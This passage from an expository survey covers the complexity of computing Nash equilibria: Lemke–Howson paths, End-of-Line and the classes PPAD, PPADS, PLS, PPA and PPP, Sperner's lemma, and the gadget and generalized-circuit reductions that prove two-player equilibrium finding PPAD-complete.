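| 2 | $y_2$ | $u_3$ | 3 | $(0, 1/4, 0)$ | $(0, 1/6)$ |
| 3 | $x_3$ | $v_1$ | 4 | $(0, 1/4, 1/6)$ | $(0, 1/6)$ |
| 4 | $y_1$ | $u_2$ | 2 | $(0, 1/4, 1/6)$ | $(1/12, 1/6)$ |

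The fourth pivot restores label 2, so the algorithm stops. Rescaling gives $x = (0, 3/5, 2/5)$ and $y = (1/3, 2/3)$. Rows 2 and 3 both earn 4 against this $y$, while row 1 earns 3. Both columns earn $12/5$ against this $x$.

We assume that two variables never reach zero at the same time. This holds if the game is nondegenerate, meaning that no mixed strategy has more best replies than the number of actions it uses. For other games, a standard rule for breaking ties has the same effect.

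The path can't return to a point it has already visited. Each point between two pivots lacks label 2 and has exactly one label twice, from an action that is both unused and a best reply. Two variables are zero for that action, and we can only move on by raising one of them. Raising one takes us back to the previous point, and raising the other takes us to the next. Every intermediate point therefore has exactly two neighbours on the path, and returning to it from elsewhere would give it a third. The starting point has only one neighbour, which we reach by raising $x_2$, so we can't return there either. There are finitely many points, so the path must end, and it can only end at an equilibrium. This proves Nash's theorem for two players without Brouwer's theorem.

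We can also start from an equilibrium, drop label 2 and follow the path to its other end. In the example, the path from the pure equilibrium of row 1 and column 1 leads to the equilibrium $x = (2/3, 1/3, 0)$ and $y = (2/3, 1/3)$. In a nondegenerate game, the paths for label 2 pair up all the equilibria, including the artificial one, so the number of real equilibria is odd. This game has three, as does the game of the two friends.

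Giving up a different label can lead to a different equilibrium, but some equilibria may not be reachable this way. Robert Wilson found a game with three rows and three columns in which all six labels lead from the artificial equilibrium to the same equilibrium, although the game has two others.

### Exponentially long paths

The algorithm's only free choice is the label, so a convincing example of its slowness must have a long path for every label. Rahul Savani and Bernhard von Stengel constructed such games, first in *Exponentially many steps for finding a Nash equilibrium in a bimatrix game* (2004) and then in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (2006). Each player has an even number $d$ of actions, and there is a single equilibrium. The length of the longest path grows like $2.06^d$ and that of the shortest like $1.43^d$. With six actions each, the algorithm takes 88 steps if we give up label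 1 and 16 if we give up label 9. With a hundred actions each, their formulas give more than $10^{16}$ steps even for the label with the shortest path.

McLennan and Tourky found a shorter proof of the same result. When the Lemke–Howson algorithm runs on an imitation game, every second step is a step of a related algorithm of Lemke's, and Walter Morris had constructed exponentially long paths for that algorithm in 1994.

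Each of Savani and von Stengel's square games has only one equilibrium, which uses every action, so we can still find it easily by guessing that all actions are in use and solving linear equations. To rule out this shortcut, they extended the construction to games with $d$ rows and $2d$ columns, in which the column player uses only half of the columns. If we shuffle the columns at random, guessing which ones are in use takes about $0.7 \times 1.66^d$ attempts on average. These games are hard for two particular methods, but a different algorithm might still find equilibria quickly.

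### End-of-Line and PPAD

The proof that the Lemke–Howson path ends at an equilibrium uses few details of the game. It requires a graph in which no point has more than two neighbours, a known end of one path, and a quick way to compute the neighbours of any point. Papadimitriou defined a separate problem based on this structure and gave each edge a direction.

An input to End-of-Line consists of two circuits, $S$ for "successor" and $P$ for "predecessor". Each takes a string of $n$ bits and returns another. There is an edge from $z$ to $z'$ if

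$$z \ne z', \qquad S(z) = z', \qquad P(z') = z.$$

An edge exists only if both circuits specify it, so every string has at most one incoming edge and at most one outgoing edge. The graph therefore consists of separate lines, cycles and isolated strings. The string of $n$ zeros, $0^n$, must have an outgoing edge and no incoming edge. The task is to find any other string with exactly one edge.

For example, with $n = 3$ we can write the eight strings as the numbers 0 to 7. Suppose the circuits produce the lines $0 \to 5 \to 3$ and $6 \to 1$ and the cycle $2 \to 7 \to 4 \to 2$. Then 3, 6 and 1 are correct answers. Following the line from 0 always leads to an answer, but with $n = 100$ the line could have up to $2^{100}$ strings.

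PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument in a directed graph", is the class of total problems that reduce to End-of-Line. It contains the problem of finding an equilibrium of a two-player game, because strings can encode the points on Lemke–Howson paths and a pivot computes each point's neighbours.

The remaining difficulty is the direction. In the middle of a path, the circuits have to determine which neighbour is the successor without knowing where the path began. As von Stengel explains, a determinant settles this. At each point, we take the constraints that hold with equality and write their coefficient vectors as the columns of a matrix, in the order of their labels. The vector that the next pivot will replace goes in the place of the missing label. The determinant has the same sign before every pivot in one direction along the path, and the opposite sign before every pivot in the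 other. We can therefore compute the direction at any point from that point alone. (Between 2005 and 2009, several groups proved that finding an equilibrium is also PPAD-complete.)

Papadimitriou proved that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if we accept only the other end of the line that starts at $0^n$ (3 in the example), rather than any end. This means that it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

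The proof uses Charles Bennett's theorem that we can make any computation reversible without using much more memory. Each state of a reversible machine has at most one successor and at most one predecessor, so the states form lines. The line that begins at the machine's starting state ends at its final state, which contains the answer. Megiddo's argument does not apply here because we cannot easily check a proposed solution. We can easily verify that 3 is an end, but we may have to follow the whole line from 0 to verify that it ends at 3.

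The same holds for games. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved that computing any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm could reach is PSPACE-complete. This is stronger than showing that the paths are long, because it applies to every method of computing those equilibria, including those that don't follow the path.

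Their result also covers homotopy methods, which start with a game whose equilibrium is obvious and follow that equilibrium as the payoffs gradually change into those of the actual game. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains that game theorists developed these methods to select one plausible equilibrium when a game has several. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's procedure is one such method, and finding the equilibrium it selects is also PSPACE-complete.

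### Sperner's lemma and Brouwer's theorem

The Lemke–Howson path exists only for two players. For more players, Papadimitriou used a path that comes from a lemma about coloured triangles.

We divide a large triangle into small ones and colour every corner of every small triangle 0, 1 or 2. The three corners of the large triangle get different colours, and each point on one of its sides gets one of the two colours at that side's ends. Points inside may have any colour. By Sperner's lemma, some small triangle has corners of all three colours.

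To prove it, we call an edge a door if one of its ends has colour 0 and the other has colour 1. The sides 0–2 and 1–2 of the large triangle contain no doors, but the side 0–1 may contain several. We therefore add a point of colour 0 outside that side and join it to every point on the side. None of the new triangles this creates has a point of colour 2, and the only door on the outer boundary now joins the new point to the corner of colour 1.

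We walk in through this door. If the third corner of the triangle we enter has colour 2, we are done. Otherwise it has colour 0 or 1, and the triangle has exactly one other door, so we leave through that. We can't enter a triangle twice, because it would need a third door, and we can't get back outside, because there is only one door to the outside. There are finitely many triangles, so the walk must end in one with all three colours.

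For example, divide the large triangle into four by joining the midpoints of its sides. Give the midpoint of side 0–2 colour 0 and the other two midpoints colour 1. The walk passes through the two new triangles and enters the small triangle at corner 0. It then crosses the middle triangle and ends in the small triangle at corner 2, whose vertices have colours 0, 1 and 2.

The walk also has a direction. If the 0 is on our left when we go through the first door, it will be on our left at every later door. We can therefore use the colours alone to identify the exit door of any triangle along the way. Suppose that there are exponentially many triangles and that a circuit computes the colours. A small extension of this circuit computes the successor and predecessor of every triangle, so the problem of finding a three-coloured triangle is in PPAD.

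Brouwer's theorem for the triangle follows from the lemma. We describe a point $p$ by its weights $p_0, p_1, p_2$ on the three corners, which are nonnegative and sum to one. Let $f$ be a continuous map from the triangle to itself. We give $p$ a colour $i$ for which

$$p_i > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad f(p)_i \le p_i.$$

Such a colour always exists, because the weights of $f(p)$ also sum to one, so they can't exceed the weights of $p$ at every corner where $p$ has weight. A corner has weight only on itself, and a point on a side has weight only on the two ends of that side, so the colouring satisfies the rules.

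By Sperner's lemma, some small triangle has a corner of each colour, so for each $i$ there is a corner at which $f$ does not raise weight $i$. Suppose that each weight varies by at most $\delta$ within a small triangle, and that the weights of $f(x)$ change at most $L$ times as much as those of $x$. Then $f$ raises no weight by more than $(L+1)\delta$ anywhere in that triangle. The changes in the three weights sum to zero, so $f$ lowers no weight by more than $2(L+1)\delta$.

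We have found a point that $f$ hardly moves. If we repeat this with smaller and smaller triangles, some sequence of these points converges, and by continuity $f$ doesn't move the limit. In higher dimensions, Papadimitriou builds the walk one dimension at a time. In a tetrahedron, the doors are triangles with colours 0, 1 and 2, and a walk within one face finds the first door.

To reach games, we apply this to the map that Nash used in 1951. If the map leaves a pair of strategies almost where it is, the pair is almost an equilibrium. To check this, consider a player with $n$ actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, and suppose that the map changes none of the player's probabilities by more than $\delta$. Let $h_i$ be the payoff of action $i$ minus that of the current mixture, so that $g_i = \max(h_i, 0)$ and $\sum_i x_i h_i = 0$. With $G = \sum_k g_k$, Nash's formula gives

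$$(1+G)(x_i' - x_i) = g_i - x_i G.$$

If we multiply by $h_i$ and add up over all actions, the last term disappears and we get

$$\sum_i g_i^2 = (1+G)\sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\,h_i \le (n+1)\,n\,\delta,$$

because $G \le n$. No action therefore beats the mixture by more than $(n+1)\sqrt{\delta}$. This works for any number of players, so finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD.

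Papadimitriou also proved a converse, that End-of-Line reduces to Sperner's problem in three dimensions. The reduction draws every line of the graph as a thin tube inside a cube divided into many small cubes. Nearly all points in the large cube have colour 0. Inside a tube, colours 1, 2 and 3 occupy three sectors that meet along the core, and the tube's thickness keeps the core away from colour 0. All four colours meet only where a tube begins or ends, so a small cube with all four colours gives an end of a line. Finding approximate fixed points of Brouwer maps is therefore PPAD-complete.

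The tubes can pass each other in three dimensions, but in a plane they would have to cross. Papadimitriou left the two-dimensional case open, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng later solved it by reconnecting the lines at each crossing so that they turn away from each other. The reconnection may change which beginning is joined to which end, but it creates no new ends, and any end is a solution to End-of-Line.

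### PLS, PPA, PPADS and PPP

In 1988, David Johnson, Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis defined PLS, the first class based on the reason a solution exists. Papadimitriou's 1994 paper added PPA, PPAD and PPP, and mentioned the variant that later became PPADS. Stephen Cook had independently thought of PPP. Each class consists of the problems that reduce to its complete problem.

| Class | Input | Solution | Why one exists |
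|---|---|---|---|
| PLS | A circuit that gives each string a cost and a short list of neighbours | A string with no cheaper neighbour | Every finite directed graph without cycles has a sink (a node with no edge going out) |
| PPA | A circuit that lists up to two neighbours of each string, where $0^n$ has one | Another string with one neighbour | Every finite graph has an even number of nodes with an odd number of edges |
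| PPADS | The two circuits of End-of-Line | The last string of a line | Every finite line that begins must end |
| PPP | A circuit $C$ from $n$ bits to $n$ bits | A string with $C(x) = 0^n$, or two strings with the same output | The pigeonhole principle |

A typical problem in PLS is to find a round trip through a list of cities that we can't shorten by exchanging two roads for two others. We can keep making exchanges until none helps, but this may take exponentially many steps. The problem is PLS-complete for a more elaborate set of exchanges that Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan devised.

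Papadimitriou's main example for PPA comes from a theorem of Cedric Smith. If three roads meet in every town and we know a round trip that visits each town once, then there is a second such trip. To find it, we remove a road $xy$ from the known trip, which leaves a path from $x$ to $y$ through all the towns. The third road at $y$, besides $xy$ and the last road of the path, leads to some town $w$. We add that road and remove the one by which the old path left $w$. This gives a path from $x$ that ends in a different town. We repeat the step from there, always adding the road that doesn't undo the previous step. This process can't repeat a path, for the same reason as in Lemke–Howson. It stops when the path ends at $y$ again, and adding $xy$ then completes a second round trip.

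This walk seems to lack a direction. If we start in the middle, we know of no way to tell which step leads away from the known trip. This is the main difference between PPA and PPAD.

One problem in PPP is Equal Sums. The input is $n$ positive whole numbers whose total is less than $2^n - 1$, and the task is to find two different subsets with the same sum. For instance, the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 7 have 16 subsets but only 15 possible sums, from 0 to 14, so two subsets must have the same sum, in this case $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$. PPP is connected to cryptography because a fast algorithm for all of PPP would rule out one-way permutations, which are rearrangements of the $n$-bit strings that are easy to compute and hard to undo.

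The known inclusions are

$$\text{PPAD} \subseteq \text{PPADS} \subseteq \text{PPP}, \qquad \text{PPAD} \subseteq \text{PPA}.$$

For PPA, we ignore the directions of the edges. PPADS contains PPAD because the last string of a line is also a valid answer to End-of-Line. To reduce PPADS to PPP, we map each string to its successor, or to itself if it has none. Nothing maps to $0^n$, so a solver has to return two strings with the same output, which exist only at the end of a line. In the example with eight strings, both 5 and 3 map to 3.

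Goldberg and Papadimitriou report that there are oracles that rule out essentially every other inclusion among the five classes. They also list natural problems that are not known to belong to any of the five. One is to find a prime between $n$ and $2n$. Another is to find $n$ nodes in a graph of $4^n$ nodes, described by a circuit, such that either all $n$ are joined to each other or no two are joined. Factoring reduces to PPA and to PPP, but only by randomized reductions.

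Goldberg and Papadimitriou point out that all five existence arguments fail for infinite graphs, since an infinite line can begin and never end. They explain this using a theorem Jacques Herbrand published in 1930. If such an argument also held for infinite structures, the corresponding search problem would have a polynomial-time algorithm.

### Equilibria of positive index

Until recently, the known complete problems for PPADS had circuits or Turing machines in their inputs. In 2019 Constantinos Daskalakis asked for a natural complete problem without them. In September 2026, Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues gave one in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete*. The problem is to find a Nash equilibrium of positive index in a two-player game.

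Lloyd Shapley had assigned an index of $+1$ or $-1$ to every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game in 1974. In such an equilibrium, both players use the same number of actions, $k$. We add a constant so that all payoffs are positive and let $A'$ and $B'$ be the parts of the payoff matrices that belong to the actions in use. Then

$$\text{index} = (-1)^{k+1}\,\text{sign}(\det A' \cdot \det B').$$

A pure equilibrium always has index $+1$, because $k = 1$ and both determinants are positive numbers. For the mixed equilibrium of the two friends, adding 1 to every payoff gives

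$$A' = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B' = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Both determinants are 5 and $k = 2$, so the index is $-1$. The indices in this game add up to $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and Shapley proved that the sum is 1 in every nondegenerate game. Every such game therefore has an equilibrium of index $+1$.

Game theorists have other reasons to prefer these equilibria. An isolated equilibrium has index $+1$ exactly when we can make it the game's only equilibrium by adding actions that are inferior replies to it. For a broad family of processes in which players gradually adjust their strategies, an isolated equilibrium that attracts all nearby play must also have index $+1$, but some equilibria of index $+1$ do not attract nearby play.

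The index determines the direction of the Lemke–Howson paths. If we count the artificial equilibrium as $-1$, each path runs from an endpoint of index $-1$ to an endpoint of index $+1$. Equilibria of index $+1$ are therefore the final points of paths, so the problem of finding one is in PPADS.

Proving completeness was harder, because a reduction from End-of-Line to games could introduce equilibria of index $+1$ that don't correspond to the end of any line. Kontogiannis and colleagues draw the lines in a plane, using Chen and Deng's treatment of crossings, and construct a map with one fixed point for each end of a line other than the given start. They then convert the map into a linear complementarity problem and that problem into an imitation game, and prove that both steps preserve the sign of the relevant determinant. Every equilibrium of index $+1$ in the final game therefore gives the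 last string of a line.

The theorem assumes that the game is nondegenerate, and checking this is coNP-complete. Kontogiannis and colleagues remove the assumption by also accepting any equilibrium at which the index is undefined, for example because an unused action is also a best response.

How hard it is to find an equilibrium of a two-player game depends on which equilibria are acceptable. The problem is PPAD-complete if any equilibrium will do, PPADS-complete if the index must be $+1$, and PSPACE-complete if the equilibrium must be one that the Lemke–Howson algorithm would reach. Nobody has proved that PPADS is larger than PPAD, so requiring index $+1$ may not make the problem harder.

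## The proof that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, 2005 to 2009

Nash's proof reduces finding an equilibrium to finding a Brouwer fixed point. Papadimitriou used this in 1994 to show that the problem of finding an equilibrium is in PPAD, and he conjectured that it is PPAD-complete. Proving the conjecture required a reduction in the other direction, which nobody found for eleven years. Such a reduction turns any End-of-Line graph into a game, and any equilibrium of that game into an end of a line.

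### Expectations in 2005

Many researchers expected two-player games to be easier than games with three or more players. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) recall in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that this was because two-player games always have a rational equilibrium and methods similar to linear programming apply to them. The papers that led up to the proof even contained a conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm exists for two players.

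A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games also seemed plausible because of the history of zero-sum games. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, compare the two. For both, an existence theorem came first, then a practical algorithm that moves from corner to corner, then examples on which that algorithm takes exponentially long. Khachiyan's polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games followed half a century after von Neumann's theorem, and by 2005 half a century had also passed since Nash's theorem.

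The first version of the proof (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2005) appeared on September 26 and covered games with four or more players. The later journal article has the same title, and the next four subsections follow it.

### Drawing the graph in a cube

The proof starts with Papadimitriou's idea of drawing an End-of-Line graph as tubes in a cube. Daskalakis and colleagues choose a simple route for the tubes. They divide the cube into small cubes, $2^m$ along each side, where $m = n + 4$ for a graph on $n$-bit strings, and use the side of a small cube as the unit of length.

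Each string $u$, read as a number, gets a short segment near one edge of the floor, from $(8u+2, 3, 3)$ to $(8u+6, 3, 3)$. It gets a second segment near an edge of the ceiling, from $(3, 8u+6, 2^m-3)$ to $(3, 8u+10, 2^m-3)$. One line joins the first segment of $u$ to its second. If the graph has an edge from $u$ to $v$, another line joins the second segment of $u$ to the first segment of $v$.

These connecting lines run in the $y$ direction along the floor, vertically between floor and ceiling, and in the $x$ direction along the ceiling. Each has its own $x$-coordinate on the floor and its own $y$-coordinate on the ceiling, at least 4 units from the next, so no two lines cross.

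Each small cube has one of four colours, and each colour is a direction in which the function moves points:

$$\delta_1 = (\alpha,0,0), \quad \delta_2 = (0,\alpha,0), \quad \delta_3 = (0,0,\alpha), \quad \delta_0 = (-\alpha,-\alpha,-\alpha).$$

The step $\alpha$ is much shorter than the side of a small cube. The four vectors add up to zero, but no average of only three of them is zero, so a point can stay where it is only if all four colours occur next to it.

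The colouring follows Papadimitriou's. The four small cubes around each piece of line have colours 1, 2, 3 and 3, so all four colours meet only at the ends of lines. They do not meet at the known start $0^n$, because its line begins in a corner of the large cube where the nearby faces already have colours 1, 2 and 3.

A circuit can find the colour of any small cube without following a line. It reads the numbers $u$ and $v$ from the small cube's coordinates and uses the circuits $S$ and $P$ to check whether the graph has an edge from $u$ to $v$. So the function has a short description even though the cube contains $2^{3m}$ small cubes.

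### Arithmetic with games

The next step is to build a graphical game, in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others, that evaluates this function. Every player has two actions, 0 and 1, so a mixed strategy is given by the probability $p$ of playing 1. The probabilities of three players represent the coordinates of a point in the cube. The other players are arranged in small groups that work as gates. The payoffs in each gate force one player's probability, at equilibrium, to be a chosen function of the others' probabilities.

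The addition gate has two input players $a$ and $b$, an output player $c$ and a helper $w$.

| Player | Earns from action 0 | Earns from action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 1 for each of $a$ and $b$ that plays 1 | 1 if $c$ plays 1 |
| $c$ | 1 if $w$ plays 1 | 1 if $w$ plays 0 |

In expectation, $w$ earns $p_a + p_b$ from action 0 and $p_c$ from action 1, while $c$ does best to play the opposite of $w$. We claim that in every equilibrium

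$$p_c = \min(p_a + p_b,\ 1).$$

Suppose $p_c$ were larger. Since $p_c \le 1$, it would exceed $p_a + p_b$, so $w$ would play 1 for certain. Then $c$ would play 0 for certain, so $p_c = 0$, which is not larger than $p_a + p_b$.

Suppose instead that $p_c$ were smaller than the minimum. Then $w$ would certainly play 0 and $c$ would certainly play 1, so $p_c$ would be 1, which is not smaller than the minimum. Therefore $p_c$ must equal the minimum. For example, if $p_a = 0.2$ and $p_b = 0.3$, then $p_c = 0.5$. The helper $w$ is indifferent and plays each action half of the time, which keeps $c$ indifferent too.

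The table omits the payoffs of $a$ and $b$, which can depend on other players in any way, so the output of one gate can serve as the input of the next. If players may use any action whose payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, for some $\varepsilon < 1$, the same argument shows that $p_c$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value.

Changing what $w$ earns from action 0 gives gates that copy a number, multiply it by a constant, or subtract one number from another. A comparison needs only one player, who earns $x$ in expectation from action 1 and $y$ from action 0, so plays 1 if $x > y$ and 0 if $x < y$. An OR gate can also be a single player, who earns $1/2$ from action 1 for each input that plays 1, and always earns $1/4$ from action 0. Raising the $1/4$ to $3/4$ gives an AND gate.

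To compute the function, we first read the bits of each coordinate. For $x$, we compare $x$ with $1/2$, subtract $1/2$ if $x$ is larger, compare the rest with $1/4$, and so on. Logic gates compute the colour from these bits, and arithmetic gates add the corresponding displacement to $x$, $y$ and $z$. Finally, we make the players for $x$, $y$ and $z$ the output players of these additions.

In equilibrium, each coordinate must equal itself plus its displacement, so the displacement is zero. If every gate worked perfectly, an equilibrium would give a fixed point of the function, and the fixed point would give an end of a line.

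### Comparisons that fail at a tie

The comparison gate is unreliable when $x = y$, because the player is then indifferent and may play anything. No gate can avoid this without contradicting Nash's theorem. Suppose a gate compared $x$ with $1/2$ and always gave 1 at a tie. We could feed its output through a NOT gate and use the result as $x$. Then $x \ge 1/2$ would force $x = 0$, and $x < 1/2$ would force $x = 1$, so the game would have no equilibrium. Similar loops rule out any other fixed output at a tie.

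As a result, when a point lies on or very near the boundary between two small cubes, some of its bits may be arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1. The logic gates then produce meaningless outputs, and the game could have an equilibrium that doesn't correspond to the end of a line.

Daskalakis and colleagues solved this problem by evaluating the function at many nearby points and averaging the results. They use the grid of points

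$$(x + i\alpha,\ y + j\alpha,\ z + k\alpha), \qquad -20 \le i, j, k \le 20,$$

which has $41^3 = 68{,}921$ points. The whole grid is much narrower than a small cube, so for each coordinate at most one of the 41 values can be too close to a boundary. At most $3 \times 41^2 = 5{,}043$ evaluations can therefore go wrong, and at least 63,878 are correct.

In equilibrium, the displacements at all grid points add up to zero, apart from a negligible error. Each wrong evaluation contributes at most $\alpha$ to each coordinate of the sum, so the correct displacements add up to at most about $5{,}043\,\alpha$ in each coordinate.

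Suppose that colour 1 were missing from the correct evaluations, and let $k_0$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ count the others. Only colour 0 would affect the first coordinate, so $k_0$ would be at most about 5,043. The second and third coordinates would then limit $k_2$ and $k_3$ to about 10,086 each. That makes at most about 25,215 correct evaluations, far fewer than 63,878. The same holds for colours 2 and 3, and if colour 0 were missing, nothing would cancel the other three. All four colours must therefore occur among these closely spaced points, so an end of a line is nearby. (A separate argument shows that no equilibrium lies close to a face of the large cube.)

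The averaging works only if the gates are much more accurate than $\alpha$, which is exponentially small. The proof therefore shows that finding an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard when $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small.

### From many players to four, three and two

The graphical game has a huge number of players, which we will call nodes, each with two actions. To turn it into a game with a few players who have many actions, we divide the nodes into groups and give each group a representative, who plays the new game. Each representative chooses one node in its group and an action for that node. If the other representatives choose the nodes that affect that node, the representative earns what the node would earn in the graphical game.

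Left alone, a representative would choose only the nodes with the highest payoffs. Daskalakis and colleagues prevent this by adding a side game. They pair up the representatives and number the nodes that each one represents. If both members of a pair choose nodes with the same number, one of them wins a large amount $M$ from the other. Each must be unpredictable to the other, so both choose all their nodes with nearly equal probability.

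The stakes are the same whichever action a representative picks for the chosen node, so that choice depends on the node's own payoffs. For each node, we take the probabilities of its two actions, given that its representative chooses the node. Across all nodes, these probabilities form an equilibrium of the graphical game.

The number of representatives depends on the grouping. Two nodes that affect the same third node must be in different groups, because one representative can't choose both at once. Two nodes must also be in different groups if one affects the other. In a graph where each node has at most three neighbours, a simple grouping needs ten representatives. A construction by Goldberg and Papadimitriou needs only four, and the proof of September 2005 used it.

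Within weeks, Chen and Deng, and independently Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, reduced the number of players to three by different arguments. The grouping did not seem to extend to two players, because the helper $w$ in an addition gate depends on three other nodes, and with only two representatives, the opponent can choose just one of those nodes at a time. Chen and colleagues mention this obstacle as one reason to think that two-player games might be easier.

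Before the end of 2005, Chen and Deng proved that two-player games are also PPAD-complete. Daskalakis and colleagues later found that a small change to their own proof gives the same result. The expected payoff of the helper $w$ is a sum with a separate term for each neighbour, so the opponent can choose one neighbour at a time, and the terms add up over the opponent's mixed strategy.

A gate that multiplied two variable probabilities would not have this property, but the construction multiplies only by constants. Adding a few nodes that copy others also makes it possible to split the nodes into two groups so that each node affects only nodes in the other group. One representative for each group is therefore enough.

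The reduction shows that any method for finding equilibria of two-player games could also be used to find approximate Brouwer fixed points. For zero-sum games, linear programming duality can replace Brouwer's theorem in the proof that an equilibrium exists, and it leads to an efficient method for finding one. But an efficient method for general two-player games would solve every problem in PPAD efficiently.

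### Generalized circuits

Chen and Deng's proof does not use the graphical game. The later version, by Chen and colleagues, goes through an intermediate problem that other hardness proofs have since started from.

A generalized circuit is a set of $K$ nodes and a list of gates. Each gate has at most two input nodes and one output node, and no node is the output of two gates. There are nine types of gate: set the output to a constant, multiply by a constant, copy, add, subtract, compare, AND, OR and NOT. Numbers range from 0 to $1/K$, and $1/K$ stands for "true". The problem is to assign a number to every node so that each gate's output is correct to within $\varepsilon$. When its two inputs are nearly equal, a comparison gate may output any value.

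We can compute the values in an ordinary circuit one after another, but a generalized circuit may contain cycles. For example, one gate may set $c$ to a constant, a second may set $y = c - x$, and a third may copy $y$ to $x$. No order of computation works, but $x = y = c/2$ satisfies all three gates. In general, the task amounts to finding a fixed point, and a solution always exists because every generalized circuit can be turned into a game.

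To do this with two players, Chen and Deng give each player two actions, $v$ and $v'$, for every node $v$. The basic game again has high stakes. The row player wins $M = 2K^3$ from the column player if both choose actions that belong to the same node. In equilibrium, each player must therefore play each node's two actions with total probability close to $1/K$. The number $x_v$ assigned to a node is the row player's probability of choosing $v$.

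Each gate adds small payoffs to this game. For a gate that sets $v$ to the sum of $a$ and $b$:

- The column player earns 1 extra for choosing $v$ when the row player chooses $a$ or $b$, and 1 extra for choosing $v'$ when the row player chooses $v$.
- The row player earns 1 extra when both choose $v$ or both choose $v'$.

The column player gains $x_a + x_b - x_v$ by choosing $v$ over $v'$. If this is clearly positive, the column player never uses $v'$, so neither does the row player, and $x_v$ takes its largest value, about $1/K$. If it is clearly negative, neither player uses $v$, and $x_v = 0$. As in the gate with four players, $x_v$ either equals the sum or has reached the upper limit. The column player now replaces all the helpers. The gates don't interfere, because each one changes only the rows of its output node in one payoff matrix and the columns of that node in the other.

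### Errors of one over a polynomial

Chen and colleagues proved that for every constant $c > 0$, finding an $n^{-c}$-approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with $n$ actions each is PPAD-complete. The problem therefore remains PPAD-complete when the allowed error shrinks only polynomially, without requiring accuracy to one part in $2^{n}$, which is far more precise than any real player would notice.

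The earlier proof uses a three-dimensional cube, which can hold exponentially many cells only if they are exponentially small. Chen and colleagues keep the cells at a constant size by using about $n/3$ dimensions, with eight grid points along each side, which gives $8^{n/3} = 2^n$ points.

They start with a coloured grid in the plane, for which Chen and Deng had already proved PPAD-completeness, and fold it repeatedly. Each fold replaces one long side with two shorter ones by winding it back and forth. For example, a side with 10,105 points becomes two sides with 105 and 203. The folding creates no new solutions, so anyone who finds a place in the folded grid where all colours meet can trace it back to such a place in the original.

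Two parts of the three-dimensional proof must change in $d$ dimensions. A unit cube has $2^d$ corners, too many to check, so a solution is defined as $d+1$ corners of one cube that have $d+1$ different colours. The averaging must also change, because a grid with 41 points in each direction would have $41^d$ points. Chen and colleagues instead take sample points along a single diagonal, adding the same small amount to every coordinate at each step. Each coordinate can make at most one sample unreliable, so a polynomial number of samples is enough for the reliable ones to outweigh the rest in the average.

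In *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, Rubinstein (2015) compares this method with the earlier grid. There must be many samples, all close to the original point, so the distances between them are polynomially small, and the gates' errors can be no larger. Rubinstein proved that the generalized circuit problem is PPAD-complete even when $\varepsilon$ is a constant, using a different fixed-point function for which a constant number of samples is enough.

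Chen and colleagues' proof requires an accuracy of about $n^{-12}$. To get hardness for larger errors such as $n^{-0.01}$, they pad the game with extra actions, increasing the number from $n$ to $N = n^{1200}$. This is still polynomial in $n$, and the error $n^{-12}$ equals $N^{-0.01}$ in the larger game. The padding is legitimate in complexity theory, but the result is weak evidence about games of realistic size.

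There are two common definitions of an approximate equilibrium. One requires that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. The stricter one, which the gates rely on, requires that players use only actions within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The difference doesn't matter for polynomially small errors. In an equilibrium that is $\varepsilon^2/8$-approximate in the first sense, each player puts total probability at most $\varepsilon/4$ on actions that are at least $\varepsilon/2$ worse than the best, since otherwise the player could gain more than $\varepsilon^2/8$ by moving that probability to a best action. If both players drop these actions and scale up the probabilities of the rest, the result is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in the strict sense.

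The theorem rules out a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, an algorithm that finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$, because with $\varepsilon = n^{-c}$ such an algorithm would solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time. The theorem also implies that finding just the first $(1+c)\log n$ bits of each probability in an exact equilibrium is as hard as finding the full equilibrium. With a thousand actions and $c = 1$, that is about twenty bits per probability.

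The theorem does not cover errors that stay constant as the game grows. For two players, a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for constant errors was already known, so showing hardness in that case needs a different kind of evidence. Chen and colleagues also used the theorem to show that small random changes to the payoffs are unlikely to make equilibria easy to find.

### Restricted games

The games in these proofs are highly artificial, but simplifying them by limiting the payoffs to two values doesn't make equilibria easier to find. Abbott, Kane and Valiant had shown in 2005 how to turn any two-player game with whole-number payoffs into a polynomial-size win-lose game, in which every payoff is 0 or 1. Together with Chen and Deng's theorem, this makes finding a Nash equilibrium PPAD-complete even for two-player win-lose games.

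Chen, Teng and Valiant extended the hardness result to polynomially small errors in 2007, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). Bilò and Mavronicolas proved in 2021 that finding an exact equilibrium remains PPAD-complete in symmetric win-lose games, where the two players have the same actions and interchangeable roles.

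Chen and colleagues proved that sparse games, in which most payoffs are zero, have no fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for Nash equilibria unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time. McLennan and Tourky's reduction shows that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even in imitation games, where one player only tries to match the other.

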